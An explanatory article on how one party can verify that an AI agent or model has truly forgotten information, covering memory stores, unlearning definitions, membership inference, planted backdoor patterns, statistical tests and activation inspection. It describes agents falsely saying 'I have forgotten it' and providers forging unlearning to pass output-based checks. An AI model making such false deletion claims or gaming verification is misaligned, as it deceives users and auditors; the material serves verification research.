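# Can One AI Agent Verify That Another Has Forgotten Something?

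## What an AI agent stores, and what it means to forget it

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps on someone's behalf. It reads messages, calls other software and writes notes that it will read again later. Agents that run for weeks store a lot of information, including some that people want deleted, such as a password a user pasted in by mistake or a price a company shared in confidence. The underlying model can also learn dangerous knowledge in training. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation create a legal duty to erase personal data on request, under certain conditions. The company that runs the agent, or the agent itself, then reports that the information is gone, and whoever asked has to decide how far to trust that report. The requester may also be an AI agent, whose only evidence is the messages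 it receives.

Suppose a printing firm sends an agent to buy a used press listed at 90,000 euros, and the agent learns that the seller would accept 74,000. The talks fail for another reason. The seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to forget the figure, and the buyer's agent replies, "I have forgotten it." If that is false, the firm could return in the spring and open at 74,000, and the seller would lose up to 16,000 euros of bargaining room. The same loss could recur with any other buyer who learns the figure. The *holder* is the party that had the information and claims to have forgotten it, here the buyer's agent together with the firm that runs it. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim, here the seller's agent.

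### Where the figure can remain

The figure arrives as text in the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next reply: instructions, the conversation so far, and results from other software. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, while a separate program stores the messages and feeds some of them back in with each new turn. Ending the session therefore clears the context, but continuing the talks does not, even if the context only holds the last few messages. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the context held five messages, and the one naming the user's city had dropped out. A reply still revealed where the user lived, because an earlier reply had carried the information forward.

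As the model reads, the server computes numbers called keys and values for each piece of text, which let the model refer back to what came before. Servers store these numbers in a cache (the KV cache) so they don't have to recompute them when another request begins with the same text. On its recent models, OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. The cache contains no text, but *Shadow in the Cache*, a study of what such caches leak, describes several ways to reconstruct a user's input from them.

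Most agents also save the conversation itself. The saved message containing the 74,000 is the *source record*. The agent later uses source records to write summaries, facts about the seller and plans for another round, which are *derived memory*. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had a small language model keep the memory of a set of long conversations, and it wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. It copied 14 of the 35 secrets they had planted verbatim into derived memories. A derived memory can also reveal the figure without containing its digits, for example in a note that the seller would drop 16,000 from the list price. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts can often still be recovered from scattered indirect evidence after the message that disclosed them is gone.

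To search old notes by meaning, memory software stores an embedding of each one, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its content. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. For one commercial embedding model, it rebuilt 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word. The researchers did not measure how often it recovers numbers in the text correctly, so it is unclear whether a price of 74,000 would come back as 74,000. Deleting an embedding may also fail to erase it. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 records from ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, and then read all 500 embeddings out of the files on disk.

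Backups hold earlier copies of all these stores. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers a joint action in which European privacy authorities examined how organisations handle deletion. According to a summary by the compliance firm VinciWorks, half of the participating authorities reported that organisations lack clear procedures for deleting personal data from backups. Restoring a backup can then unintentionally bring back deleted data.

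If the printing firm later trains a model on its agents' conversations, the figure can enter the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The weights have no row for the firm to delete. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks memorise some of their training data and that others can later extract it. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it resembles the retrained one, which takes far less computation.

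Finally, the agent may have emailed the figure to a purchasing manager, entered it in a shared spreadsheet, or sent it to another agent that was comparing offers. Each of these actions leaves a copy outside the agent's own memory. Even within a single product, deleting information from one store does not delete it from the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes deletion in ChatGPT as a separate operation for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

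### Three meanings of "forgotten"

An agent can store information in many places, so "I have forgotten it" could be true in one sense and false in another. People use "forgotten" in at least three senses.

In the narrowest sense, forgetting means that the record is gone. The firm has removed the message containing the figure, and a lookup returns nothing. This is easy to state and fairly easy to do, but it covers only the record that someone named. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates whether the record is gone from whether anyone can still recover the information, since a summary written before the deletion is a different object and survives. An empty lookup alone shows even less. In the ChromaDB case, the lookup correctly returned nothing while the embeddings were still on the disk.

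In a more demanding sense, an agent has forgotten information if it now behaves like its *never-exposed twin*, an otherwise identical agent that never received it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) gave an early general version of this standard, which they call leaving no trace, in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. They compare the real world with an imagined one in which the user never sent the data. What remains in the holder's memory and everything the holder has communicated to third parties must be the same, or nearly the same, in both. The firm fails this standard if its agent passed the 74,000 to another buyer last week, even if it thoroughly cleans its own disks today. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a running agent, whose later behaviour should match that of a twin that had the same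 session without the target information.

A correct answer proves little without the twin for comparison, because an agent that knows the market for used presses might guess 74,000 unaided. If the twin guesses it equally often, the guess is not evidence of a leak. The comparison also depends on exactly what the twin missed. If a broker had independently told the firm the same price, a twin that missed only the seller's message would still know the figure. The firm could therefore forget the message perfectly and still know the price.

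The third sense is that no recoverable copy exists anywhere. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives an official definition close to this for a single storage device. It defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This guarantee depends on how hard someone tries to recover the data. It also covers only a device that somebody has in hand, whereas "anywhere" includes devices the verifier has never heard of.

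These senses of forgetting can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, with each including the one before. An agent can match its twin in every conversation while a backup it cannot read still contains the figure. An agent can also lose every copy of the figure but keep a rule in its notes, such as "be patient with this seller, they will come down". Nobody could recover 74,000 from that rule, yet the agent bargains differently because of what it once knew.

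### How close to the twin is close enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent differ, and so would the agent and its twin. The comparison has to be between probabilities. The usual condition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Write H for what an observer sees of the holder after forgetting, and T for what the observer would see of the twin. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

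Pr[H in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T in S] + δ

Pr[T in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[H in S] + δ

Under this condition, anything the observer might see is about as likely with the holder as with the twin. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. In the unlearning literature, the outcomes are usually trained models, and the condition compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) state it in this form. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning.

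In the printing firm example, suppose S is the event that the buyer's agent opens the next negotiation between 73,000 and 75,000 euros, and the twin does so in 10% of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, e^0.1 is about 1.105, so the first line allows the holder at most 0.10 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 12%. The second line requires at least (0.10 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 8%. An agent that opened in that range 40% of the time would fail, and so would one that never did, because avoiding the figure can also show that the agent knows it.

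Triantafillou and colleagues also use a second reading, as a limit on how well any test can do. Say a verifier sees either the holder or the twin and has to tell which. Let FPR and FNR be the rates of its two kinds of mistake, taking one for the other. If the condition holds, then

FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1 − δ

and the same with the two rates exchanged. For a test that makes both mistakes equally often, the values above give an error rate of at least 47%, hardly better than tossing a coin. With ε = 3 the floor drops to about 5%, so a holder could meet the condition on paper and still be easy to tell from its twin. The size of ε matters a great deal.

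The inequality also gives a lower bound on ε from a test's error rates. If a test errs only 10% of the time in each direction, ε is at least about 2.2. A test that fails to tell the two apart shows little, because the test may be poor, so Triantafillou and colleagues try many tests and keep the strongest.

One practical difficulty is producing the twin. Researchers can do it because they run the whole experiment. Saleh and colleagues, for example, put each agent through two matched histories, one with the secret and one without. The printing firm might be able to produce a twin by replaying the talks with one message removed. The seller's agent can't, because it does not run the buyer's software, so it has to estimate how an ignorant buyer would behave.

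### What the verifier can see

How much a verifier can establish depends first on what it can reach. Auditors often describe access by colour. Black-box access means questions in and answers out; white-box access includes the weights and internal workings. The middle is less settled. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, memory stores and traces of the agent's actions but none of the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), grey-box access already reaches into the internals, and logs fall under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". It is clearer to name what the verifier actually has:

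- the agent's answers and visible conduct, and nothing else;
- internal states, such as the current context, the cache and the activations (the numbers inside the network as it works);
- the model's weights;
- a record of the procedure, such as deletion logs, training details, or a *lineage* of which stored items came from which earlier ones;
- the hardware, or at least signed evidence from the processor about which program it is running.

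More access helps a verifier only if it covers the place where the information is stored. A figure in a message store can't be found by inspecting a model's weights, and even a full search of the message store won't show what a model learned if the firm trained it on last month's conversations. For trained models, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, divide checks into behavioural ones, which study a model's responses, and parametric ones, which compare its weights with those of a model that never saw the data. They judge parametric checks generally more reliable, but these require more computation and a level of access that outsiders seldom get. In the press negotiation, the seller's agent would normally have only the other agent's answers.

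### Honest, careless and deceptive holders

The same evidence is more convincing from some holders than from others. An honest holder wants to forget and follows a sound procedure. Garg and colleagues assume the holder acts in good faith. Their definition is meant to help the holder check whether its own systems work. They set aside how to convince a user, because a malicious holder could always keep a secret copy.

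A careless holder also means well, but its procedure misses something, which is an easy mistake to make. Ameur and colleagues read the code of one version of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found that its delete operation writes the old text of the deleted memory into a history table. A firm using that version could report in good faith that it had deleted the 74,000, even though deleting them had made a new copy.

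A deceptive holder keeps the figure on purpose and shapes what the verifier sees. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may show only favourable verification results, and that some known attacks preserve the data and still pass the check.

Fairly simple tests can be quite effective against a careless holder, which isn't hiding anything and may reveal the figure in response to a few well-chosen questions. A deceptive holder can easily have its agent stay silent, so silence is weak evidence that the figure was deleted. The seller's agent usually cannot tell which kind of holder it faces, and the holder may be a mixture, such as an agent that did delete its notes but is run by a firm that quietly keeps the transcripts.

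### Why the statement itself is weak evidence

A statement is evidence to the extent that it would be less likely to be made if it were false. "I have forgotten it" is weak evidence by this standard, because a language model composes the sentence from the text in its context, and a polite confirmation is the natural reply to a request to forget, whether or not anything was deleted. The model also cannot see the firm's backups or database files, so even a sincere report can cover only a small part of what the firm stores.

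*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested a range of agent memory systems and found that a forget request changes nothing in most of them. The simplest design cannot delete anything and stores the request like any other message. If the seller's agent writes "please forget that we would accept 74,000", the buyer's memory then contains the figure twice. Commercial products can also fail to forget. Ohrimenko shows ChatGPT and Copilot bringing up facts that users had asked them to forget, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that some information still leaked after users had deleted an agent's memory completely.

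An instruction to forget can also leave the agent with both the information and an order not to reveal it. Yao and colleagues added such an instruction to agents that had seen a secret, then tested each agent with six differently worded probes. In all three test suites, every agent revealed the secret in response to at least one probe. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough in 87 to 100% of cases.

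People disagree about what would count as better evidence. Some think a verifier should question the agent hard, in many different ways, and judge it by how closely its behaviour matches the twin's. Others want to inspect the activations and weights for information that no longer appears in the agent's answers. Many cryptographers and hardware engineers would rather prove that a particular deletion procedure ran than infer it from the agent afterwards. Another proposal is to build agents that cannot keep what they learn, so that nobody has to rely on a later deletion. Sceptics answer that copying leaves no mark on the original, so nothing a holder hands over can prove that no copy survives.

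## The case for testing behaviour

People who favour behavioural tests start from the harm to the seller of the press, who loses money only if somebody bargains differently because of the 74,000 euros. If the buyer's agent bargains exactly as its never-exposed twin would, no matter who is talking to it or how they phrase their questions, the seller has lost nothing, whatever may be left on the firm's disks. On this view, a leftover copy matters only because it could change what the agent says or does, and a verifier can check that directly.

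A question can also test several stores at once, because the agent's answer can draw on its saved messages, its summaries and the model's weights. The tester therefore doesn't have to know where the figure is stored, but a question can't detect a copy in a backup that the agent never reads.

The practical argument is probably the stronger one. A tester only needs to send questions and read the replies, as any customer can. The holder doesn't have to open its servers, hand over a model or even know about the test. Companies offer many models only as an online service, so *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats black-box use as a requirement for any practical check. It also requires a test to cost little enough to run after each batch of deletions, show which route still carries the information, and cover enough routes. Coverage looks like the hardest requirement to meet,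 because the buyer's agent might never mention 74,000 and still make opening offers that cluster just below it.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. It works because models usually do a little better on examples they trained on than on new ones. A photo classifier might give the correct label 99% confidence for a photo from its training data and 90% for a similar photo it has never seen. The tester computes a score from the output, such as this confidence, and calls the item a member of the training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the tester wrongly calls fewer items members but misses more real ones. To check a deletion, the tester scores the deleted item. If the score is still above the threshold, the deletion probably failed.

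The strongest membership inference tests rely on reference models. The tester trains some models with the item and some without it, to see how each kind responds to it. A model trained without the item is effectively a never-exposed twin of the model being tested, and an outsider usually can't train one. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) studies what it calls the "most realistic regime", in which an auditor can query one deployed model but cannot train any others.

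Under those conditions the method can be very weak. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version with 30 queries and a false-accusation rate of one in a thousand. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it missed retained data 95% of the time. On a set of handwritten characters, where the model was almost as accurate on new examples as on old ones, it missed retained data 99.8% of the time. Accepting one false accusation in ten cut the misses on CIFAR-10 to 16%, but few regulators would want to accuse companies at that error rate.

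A deeper problem is that the tester often can't know the false-accusation rate. To estimate how familiar an item looks to an innocent model, the tester needs comparison items from the same source that the model never saw. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that ordinary published data rarely provides such items. Newer articles differ from older ones, for example, and a published text may have influenced other texts in the training data.

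The paper's remedy is to create the item at random. Suppose a user draws one code from a list of 1,000, publishes it and keeps the other 999 private. A model that never saw the published code is no more likely to favour it than any other, so that code will rank first about once in 1,000 tries. The user knows this figure without building a twin, so the method would suit the seller's agent, which could put such a code in its messages and later check whether the buyer's agent prefers it to the unused ones. But this would test only for the code, and the firm could delete the code while keeping the price.

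An item can also look too unfamiliar. If a model responds strangely to one person's data, it reveals that the data was once there. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods on language models and checked whether an outsider could tell from the answers which data the provider had removed. Four methods failed outright and three more passed only in part.

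### Planting a pattern

Sommer and colleagues get a much clearer signal by having users mark their data before they hand it over. Their system, Athena, works in five steps:

1. A user picks a secret pattern and a target label at random. In the image experiments the pattern was four altered pixels, and in the text experiments it was four replaced words near the end. The user adds the pattern to some of their own data, typically half, and gives those items the target label.
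2. The company trains a model on everyone's data. The model learns to answer with the target label whenever the pattern appears, and otherwise behaves almost normally. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy on unmarked photos fell from 91.0% to 90.5%.
3. The user sends the model some new marked items and records how often the pattern works. The user also tries a fresh pattern that nobody has uploaded, to learn how often the target label comes up by luck.
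4. The user asks the company to delete the data.
5. The user sends another set of marked items and counts how many get the target label. If the count reaches a threshold, the user concludes that the company kept the data.

Security researchers call such a pattern a backdoor and normally treat it as an attack. Here it does little harm, because only the user who planted it knows the trigger. The user needs to see only the model's final label, but should send the queries anonymously, since a company that recognised the user could answer from a different model.

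Suppose the pattern works 90% of the time if the company kept the data and 10% of the time if it deleted them. The user sends 20 marked items and concludes "kept" if ten or more get the target label. If the queries are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the two error rates are

False accusation = Σ (k = 10 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k) ≈ 0.0000072

Missed retention = Σ (k = 0 to 9) C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k) ≈ 0.00000071

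C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. Most of the first sum comes from exactly ten hits, which has probability 184,756 × 0.1^10 × 0.9^10, or 6.4 in a million. In total, the user would wrongly accuse an honest company about 7 times in a million and miss retained data about 7 times in ten million. Twenty questions are enough because the pattern's success rates on kept and deleted data are so far apart. If the pattern worked only half the time on kept data, the same threshold would miss retention in 41% of cases.

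The measured rates were often as far apart as in this example. On CIFAR-10 the pattern worked 95.7% of the time for users whose data was in the model and 7.8% of the time for the rest. With 30 queries and a false-accusation rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives a miss rate of about 4 in 10^24.

That last number shouldn't be taken literally, because it describes an average user and users differ. If two people pick similar patterns with the same target label, one person's pattern can keep working after an honest deletion because the other person's data is still in the model. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for such differences, a single user failed to detect retained data between 2% and 8% of the time on five of their six datasets. When three users pooled their results, this fell to 0.04% or less. The 7 in ten million above also holds only if 90% and 10% are the right rates for the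 particular user.

A company might try to strip out planted patterns. Three published defences reduced how often the patterns worked on CIFAR-10 to between 59% and 76% of the time, but with 30 queries the formula still gave a miss rate below 3 in 10,000. More thorough removal would defeat the test and still leave the company with all of the user's unmarked data. In a simulation, the pattern still worked 81% of the time after the company discarded half of the marked items. After it discarded 70%, the pattern worked 25% of the time, and the test failed to detect retained data in 80% of cases.

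Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, object that planted patterns can check only data that someone prepared before training, and most people who ask for deletion have prepared nothing. Xu and colleagues add that the signal can fade when a company later fine-tunes the model or prunes it (removes some of its parts). A faded pattern looks just like a deleted one, so the test would wrongly report a deletion. Sommer and colleagues found only slight fading after modest further training, and recommend testing soon after the request.

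The test is meant mainly for regulators. A regulator would recruit people who look like ordinary customers, give them software that marks their photos, and have them ask a face-recognition company to delete the photos. An honest company could run the same test to find bugs in its own deletion system. In either case, the result covers only the model that the user queried.

### Comparing whole distributions

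A planted pattern tests for one known effect. A verifier may instead want to know whether the holder differs from the twin in any way, including ways nobody thought to plant. Statisticians use a *two-sample test* for this kind of question, comparing observations from two sources to assess whether the sources could be the same. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026), a study led from Google Research, built a family of such tests and applied some to unlearning.

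The most relevant one estimates the hockey-stick divergence, which for a holder H and a twin T is

HS(H, T) = the largest value, over all sets S of outcomes, of Pr[H in S] − e^ε × Pr[T in S]

This is the smallest δ that satisfies the first line of the (ε, δ) condition. The buyer's agent, for example, opened between 73,000 and 75,000 euros in 40% of runs, while its twin did so in 10%. With ε = 0.1, that range alone makes the agent fail for any δ below 0.40 − 1.105 × 0.10, or about 0.29.

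The verifier doesn't know which outcomes to put in S, so the test estimates how many times more likely each outcome is under one source than under the other. It does this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are, and with regularisation, which smooths the estimate so that it doesn't fit random noise in the data. S is then the set of outcomes for which this ratio exceeds e^ε. To judge whether the resulting number is large, the test pools the two sets of observations, randomly reassigns their source labels many times, and recalculates the number each time. It reports a difference only if the original number exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones.

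Shuffling keeps false alarms at 5% for any sample size, and misses become rarer as the samples grow. Small leaks can still be hard to detect. In a separate experiment on faulty privacy algorithms, Ribero and colleagues detected one of the faults in only 17.5% of trials with 5,000 samples, but an older tool never detected it with the same number of samples.

Unlearning poses a worse problem. A "false alarm" here means reporting a difference between identical sources, but two honestly retrained models need not be identical sources. If a company retrains without the deleted data but processes the remaining examples in larger batches, it gets slightly different models, and a sensitive test will detect the difference.

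The researchers showed this with a small image classifier that had to forget ten photos from CIFAR-10. They treated each trained model as one observation and produced 5,000 models for each procedure, in ten groups of 500. At ε = 0, the hockey-stick test reported a failure every time for every procedure, including honest retraining. The table gives the share of hockey-stick tests that reported a failure at ε = 0.1, and the results of a *three-sample test* the researchers propose instead.

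| What the researchers did | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the photos, half as long | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained without the photos, larger batches | 40% | 0% |
| Trained further on the remaining photos | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned the neurons most active on the ten photos | 10% | 100% |
| Dampened the weights that mattered most to them | 10% | 100% |
| Trained on random labels for them, then on the rest | 0% | 0% |

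The two-sample test flagged both kinds of honest retraining more often than it flagged pruning or dampening. The three-sample test adds the original model, which was trained on the ten photos, and checks whether the unlearned model is closer to this original or to a retrained one. It measures closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy, an older kernel statistic. Both kinds of retraining and the random-label method passed this test, and the other three methods failed. The researchers used simplified versions of all the unlearning methods, so these results reveal little about how good the methods are in general.

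The three-sample test fixes the false alarms by using a looser standard. A model passes if it is nearer to the retrained models than to the original, even if it has moved only a little more than halfway. Some loosening is hard to avoid, though. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) cites recent theory that methods that adjust a model without retracing its original training can never match a retrained model perfectly, so a sensitive enough two-sample test would always reject the models they produce.

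Ribero also describes the intended user as an auditor who can only query a system and study its outputs. But the unlearning experiment needed thousands of models retrained without the photos, and a company that can retrain its model without the data doesn't need approximate unlearning. The test seems most useful for judging an unlearning method on small models before anyone relies on it for a large one. It might suit agents better, because a verifier can easily run the same agent hundreds of times, but somebody still has to supply the twin. In the press negotiation, that would be the buyer's firm, whose claim is being checked.

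### When the holder controls the answers

All of these tests rely on evidence that the holder produces and could deliberately shape. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed that a provider can make a model's outputs look like unlearning without changing its internal representations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They sent such submissions to three output-based tests, which used accuracy, membership inference and changes in the model's confidence. On average, the tests accepted 97.0% of the submissions when the request was to forget a whole class of images, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual images. The lowest acceptance rate for any test on any dataset was 94.2%.

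For individual images, all three tests accepted deceptive submissions more often than they accepted honestly retrained models, on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the accuracy test accepted 98.7% of the deceptive submissions and 90.4% of the retrained models. A stricter threshold would therefore have rejected honest providers before deceptive ones.

The reason is general. Accuracy, confidence and membership scores are all calculations on the same set of answers, and the provider controls the answers. Zhou and colleagues state this as a bound. Let D be the total variation distance between the conversation a tester would have with a truly unlearned model and the conversation with the deceptive provider. This distance is the largest difference in probability that any event can have between the two. Then for every test that uses only the conversation,

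|Pr[test accepts the unlearned model] − Pr[test accepts the deceptive provider]| ≤ D

If each answer differs by at most some small amount, measured the same way, D is at most the sum of those amounts. With 20 questions and a difference of 0.001 per answer, even the best possible test would accept the two at rates that differ by at most two percentage points. The bound still holds when the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers.

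The experiments were on image classifiers, and none of the three tests used planted patterns, so we can't infer from the 97% how often a provider could fool Athena. The bound also applies to Athena, but a provider that doesn't know the pattern may find it much harder to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a verifier should look inside the model, and the checker they built to do this rejected nearly all of the same submissions.

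Something similar is possible with language models, without any deceit. Tiwary and colleagues propose a system in which the original model, which keeps everything it learned, drafts each answer and a second stage screens the draft. On the deleted data, the system's answers scored about the same as those of a model retrained without that data. They also define a score that providers could offer users as evidence of deletion. It compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the deleted data, so only someone with both models can calculate it. Their system also scored very well on this measure, although the original model was still in use.

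Someone who cares only about conduct could accept this arrangement, because nobody outside the company gets the information as long as the screen works. But the company can switch the screen off next month, and nobody can tell from today's answers whether it will. This seems to be the main disagreement over behavioural testing, since supporters judge the holder by what it does now and critics worry about what it could do later with the information it still has.

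Behavioural tests are still useful for catching firms that keep data by mistake. Suppose the seller's agent starts with a 70% belief that the buyer's firm deleted the figure, 20% that it carelessly kept a copy and 10% that it kept one on purpose. Suppose a good test is passed by 95% of firms that deleted the figure, 5% of careless firms and 97% of deceptive ones. (The 97% is borrowed from the image experiments, and the other numbers are invented.) If the firm fails, the probability of a careless mistake rises from 20% to 83%, so the seller has good reason to complain and the firm has good reason to look for the copy. If it passes, that probability drops to about 1%, while the probability of deliberate retention rises from 10% to 13%. More questions of the same kind would further reduce the chance of an undetected mistake but barely change the probability of deliberate retention.

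## The case for inspecting the model's internals

A neural network computes its answer layer by layer, and only the last step produces words. People who favour internal inspection argue that a verifier should examine the earlier steps, because a holder can easily change the last one and leave the rest alone. If the buyer's agent still has the 74,000-euro figure in its context, along with an order not to reveal it, its answers may show no sign of the figure even though the figure still affects its activations.

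Inspection easily exposes some kinds of unlearning. A provider may leave the weights unchanged and only add a hidden instruction not to answer, or change how the software picks words from the model's output. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an inspector can recover the information by removing the instruction or restoring the usual way of picking words. An inspector would also notice that the original model still drafts every answer in the system Tiwary and colleagues propose.

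Most unlearning methods do change the weights, and checking those changes takes more work. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise from a language model's activations which texts the model should have forgotten. They found traces after every major unlearning method they tried, even where standard scores suggested success. They also estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models share. Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that information remains. They suggest that a value near zero might certify forgetting, but that seems too generous, since the model could hold information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

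### Comparing a model before and after

Zhou and colleagues, whose deceptive submissions fooled three output-based tests, offer Representation Unlearning Verification as the remedy. The verifier runs the original and the unlearned model on the same photos and compares their activations in four ways:

- **Activation route:** how far the set of active units has changed, counting both the units above zero and the strongest tenth.
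- **Representation shift:** how far the whole list of activations has turned in direction.
- **Neighbourhood:** how many of the ten reference photos with the most similar activations have dropped out of the top ten.
- **Support:** how far the photo has drifted from reference photos of its own class, judged by its rank among the other photos.

Any update to a model moves its activations a little, so the verifier takes the same measurements on an equal number of photos that the model was allowed to keep and subtracts their average from the average for the forgotten photos. When the request concerns individual photos, these controls come from the same classes as the forgotten photos. In one experiment, dropping the controls cut the share of correct decisions from 99.1% to 84.2% for requests to forget a whole class, and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual photos.

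The verifier then uses a permutation test, which shuffles labels as the two-sample test does, to check whether the remaining gaps could be due to chance. It shuffles the labels 1,000 times, expresses each of the four real gaps in standard deviations of the shuffled gaps, and keeps the second largest. The model passes if that number exceeds about 95% of the values from the shuffles. Using the second largest prevents one outlier from passing a model, but doesn't require an unlearning method to disturb all four measures. In tests of forgetting whole classes, honest retraining moved the measures by 2.7 to 3.5 standard deviations on average, while the deceptive submissions moved them by 0.02 at most.

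Across six unlearning methods and three image collections, the test accepted 98.9% of the models that had forgotten a whole class of images and 94.9% of those that had forgotten individual photos. It rejected 99.5% of the deceptive submissions for class requests and 99.8% of those for individual photos. All the models were image classifiers, so the test may not be as accurate on language models.

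The test also measures whether the model's treatment of the photos has changed, not whether the information is gone. Zhou and colleagues retrained some models after removing only part of the data named in the request. When they removed three quarters of it, the test still accepted the model 84% of the time for class requests and 65% of the time for individual photos. A firm that secretly kept a quarter of the photos would probably pass.

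An older method by a different team works with the weights. Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024), in *TruVRF*, train a model briefly on chosen data and add up how far its weights move:

sensitivity = Σ |weight before − weight after| / learning rate

Training a model on data changes its weights less if the model was already trained on that data. TruVRF measures this change, called sensitivity, to catch providers that ignore a deletion request, delete only part of the data, or delete somebody else's data instead. To estimate how much a provider deleted, the verifier first trains its own models on different amounts of data. If sensitivity rises by 2 units for every 100 dog photos removed, and the provider's model shows a rise of 10, the provider removed about 500. In the original experiments, the checks on classes and individual photos were right more than 90% of the time on average, and the estimated amounts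 were off by 4.8% to 8.2%.

TruVRF did much worse against the deceptive submissions, rejecting 79.6% of them for individual photos but only 15.7% for whole classes. The forger fakes forgetting a class by retraining only the model's last layer. The size of a weight update depends on how wrong the model's answer is, so this retraining can make the model appear to have forgotten photos that its earlier layers still retain information about.

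Representation Unlearning Verification avoids this by looking at the earlier layers directly. It needs no weights either, only software that runs both models and passes on their activations. But Zhou and colleagues assume that this software reports the activations faithfully. If the holder runs it, they could send activations from a different model, much as they could send false answers. Hardware that signs a statement of which program is running may help.

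They also argue that forging the activations inside a submitted model would be expensive. The surest way would be to actually carry out the unlearning, record the resulting activations, and then train a model that hasn't unlearned the data to reproduce them. The cost should deter a provider that only wants to save money on unlearning, but it may not deter one that wants to keep the data and is willing to pay for the forgery.

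### Turning a language model's activations into words

A verifier can try to read a language model's activations as words. The model's final step scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the simplest tool, the logit lens, applies that step to the activations of an earlier layer. This works badly if the earlier layer encodes information differently from the final layer, and unlearning can change the encoding without removing the information.

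The Jacobian lens corrects for some of this. It first measures, over a collection of ordinary texts, how small changes in a middle layer affect a later one, and averages the results into a matrix J. For middle-layer activations h,

word scores = W × Norm(J × h)

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix it uses to score words. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens on models whose prompts contained a false statement and counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the middle layers.

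Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, turned the lens into an audit called J-Access. They worked with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, some of whom the models then had to forget. Each audit question concerns a forgotten author without giving the name. If the model's answer doesn't contain any part of the name either, the auditor applies the lens to a band of middle and late layers. The question counts as a hit if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring words at any of the places examined. Let A be the share of these silent questions that produce a hit. The score is

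J-Access = (A of unlearned model − A of twin) / (A of original model − A of twin)

The auditor uses the same questions for all three models. Suppose the unlearned model does not give the name in response to 100 questions. The lens finds the name on 45 of them in the unlearned model, on 60 in the original, and on 10 in the never-exposed twin, where the name can turn up by chance. The score is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.70. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in the twin.

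Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly released models produced by eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, the name was more accessible than in the twin, and in 73% the difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the twin. Scores varied widely by method. NPO, which trains the model to disfavour the old answers, had a median of 0.00. A method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, which suggests that it changed the reply but left the layers before it mostly unchanged.

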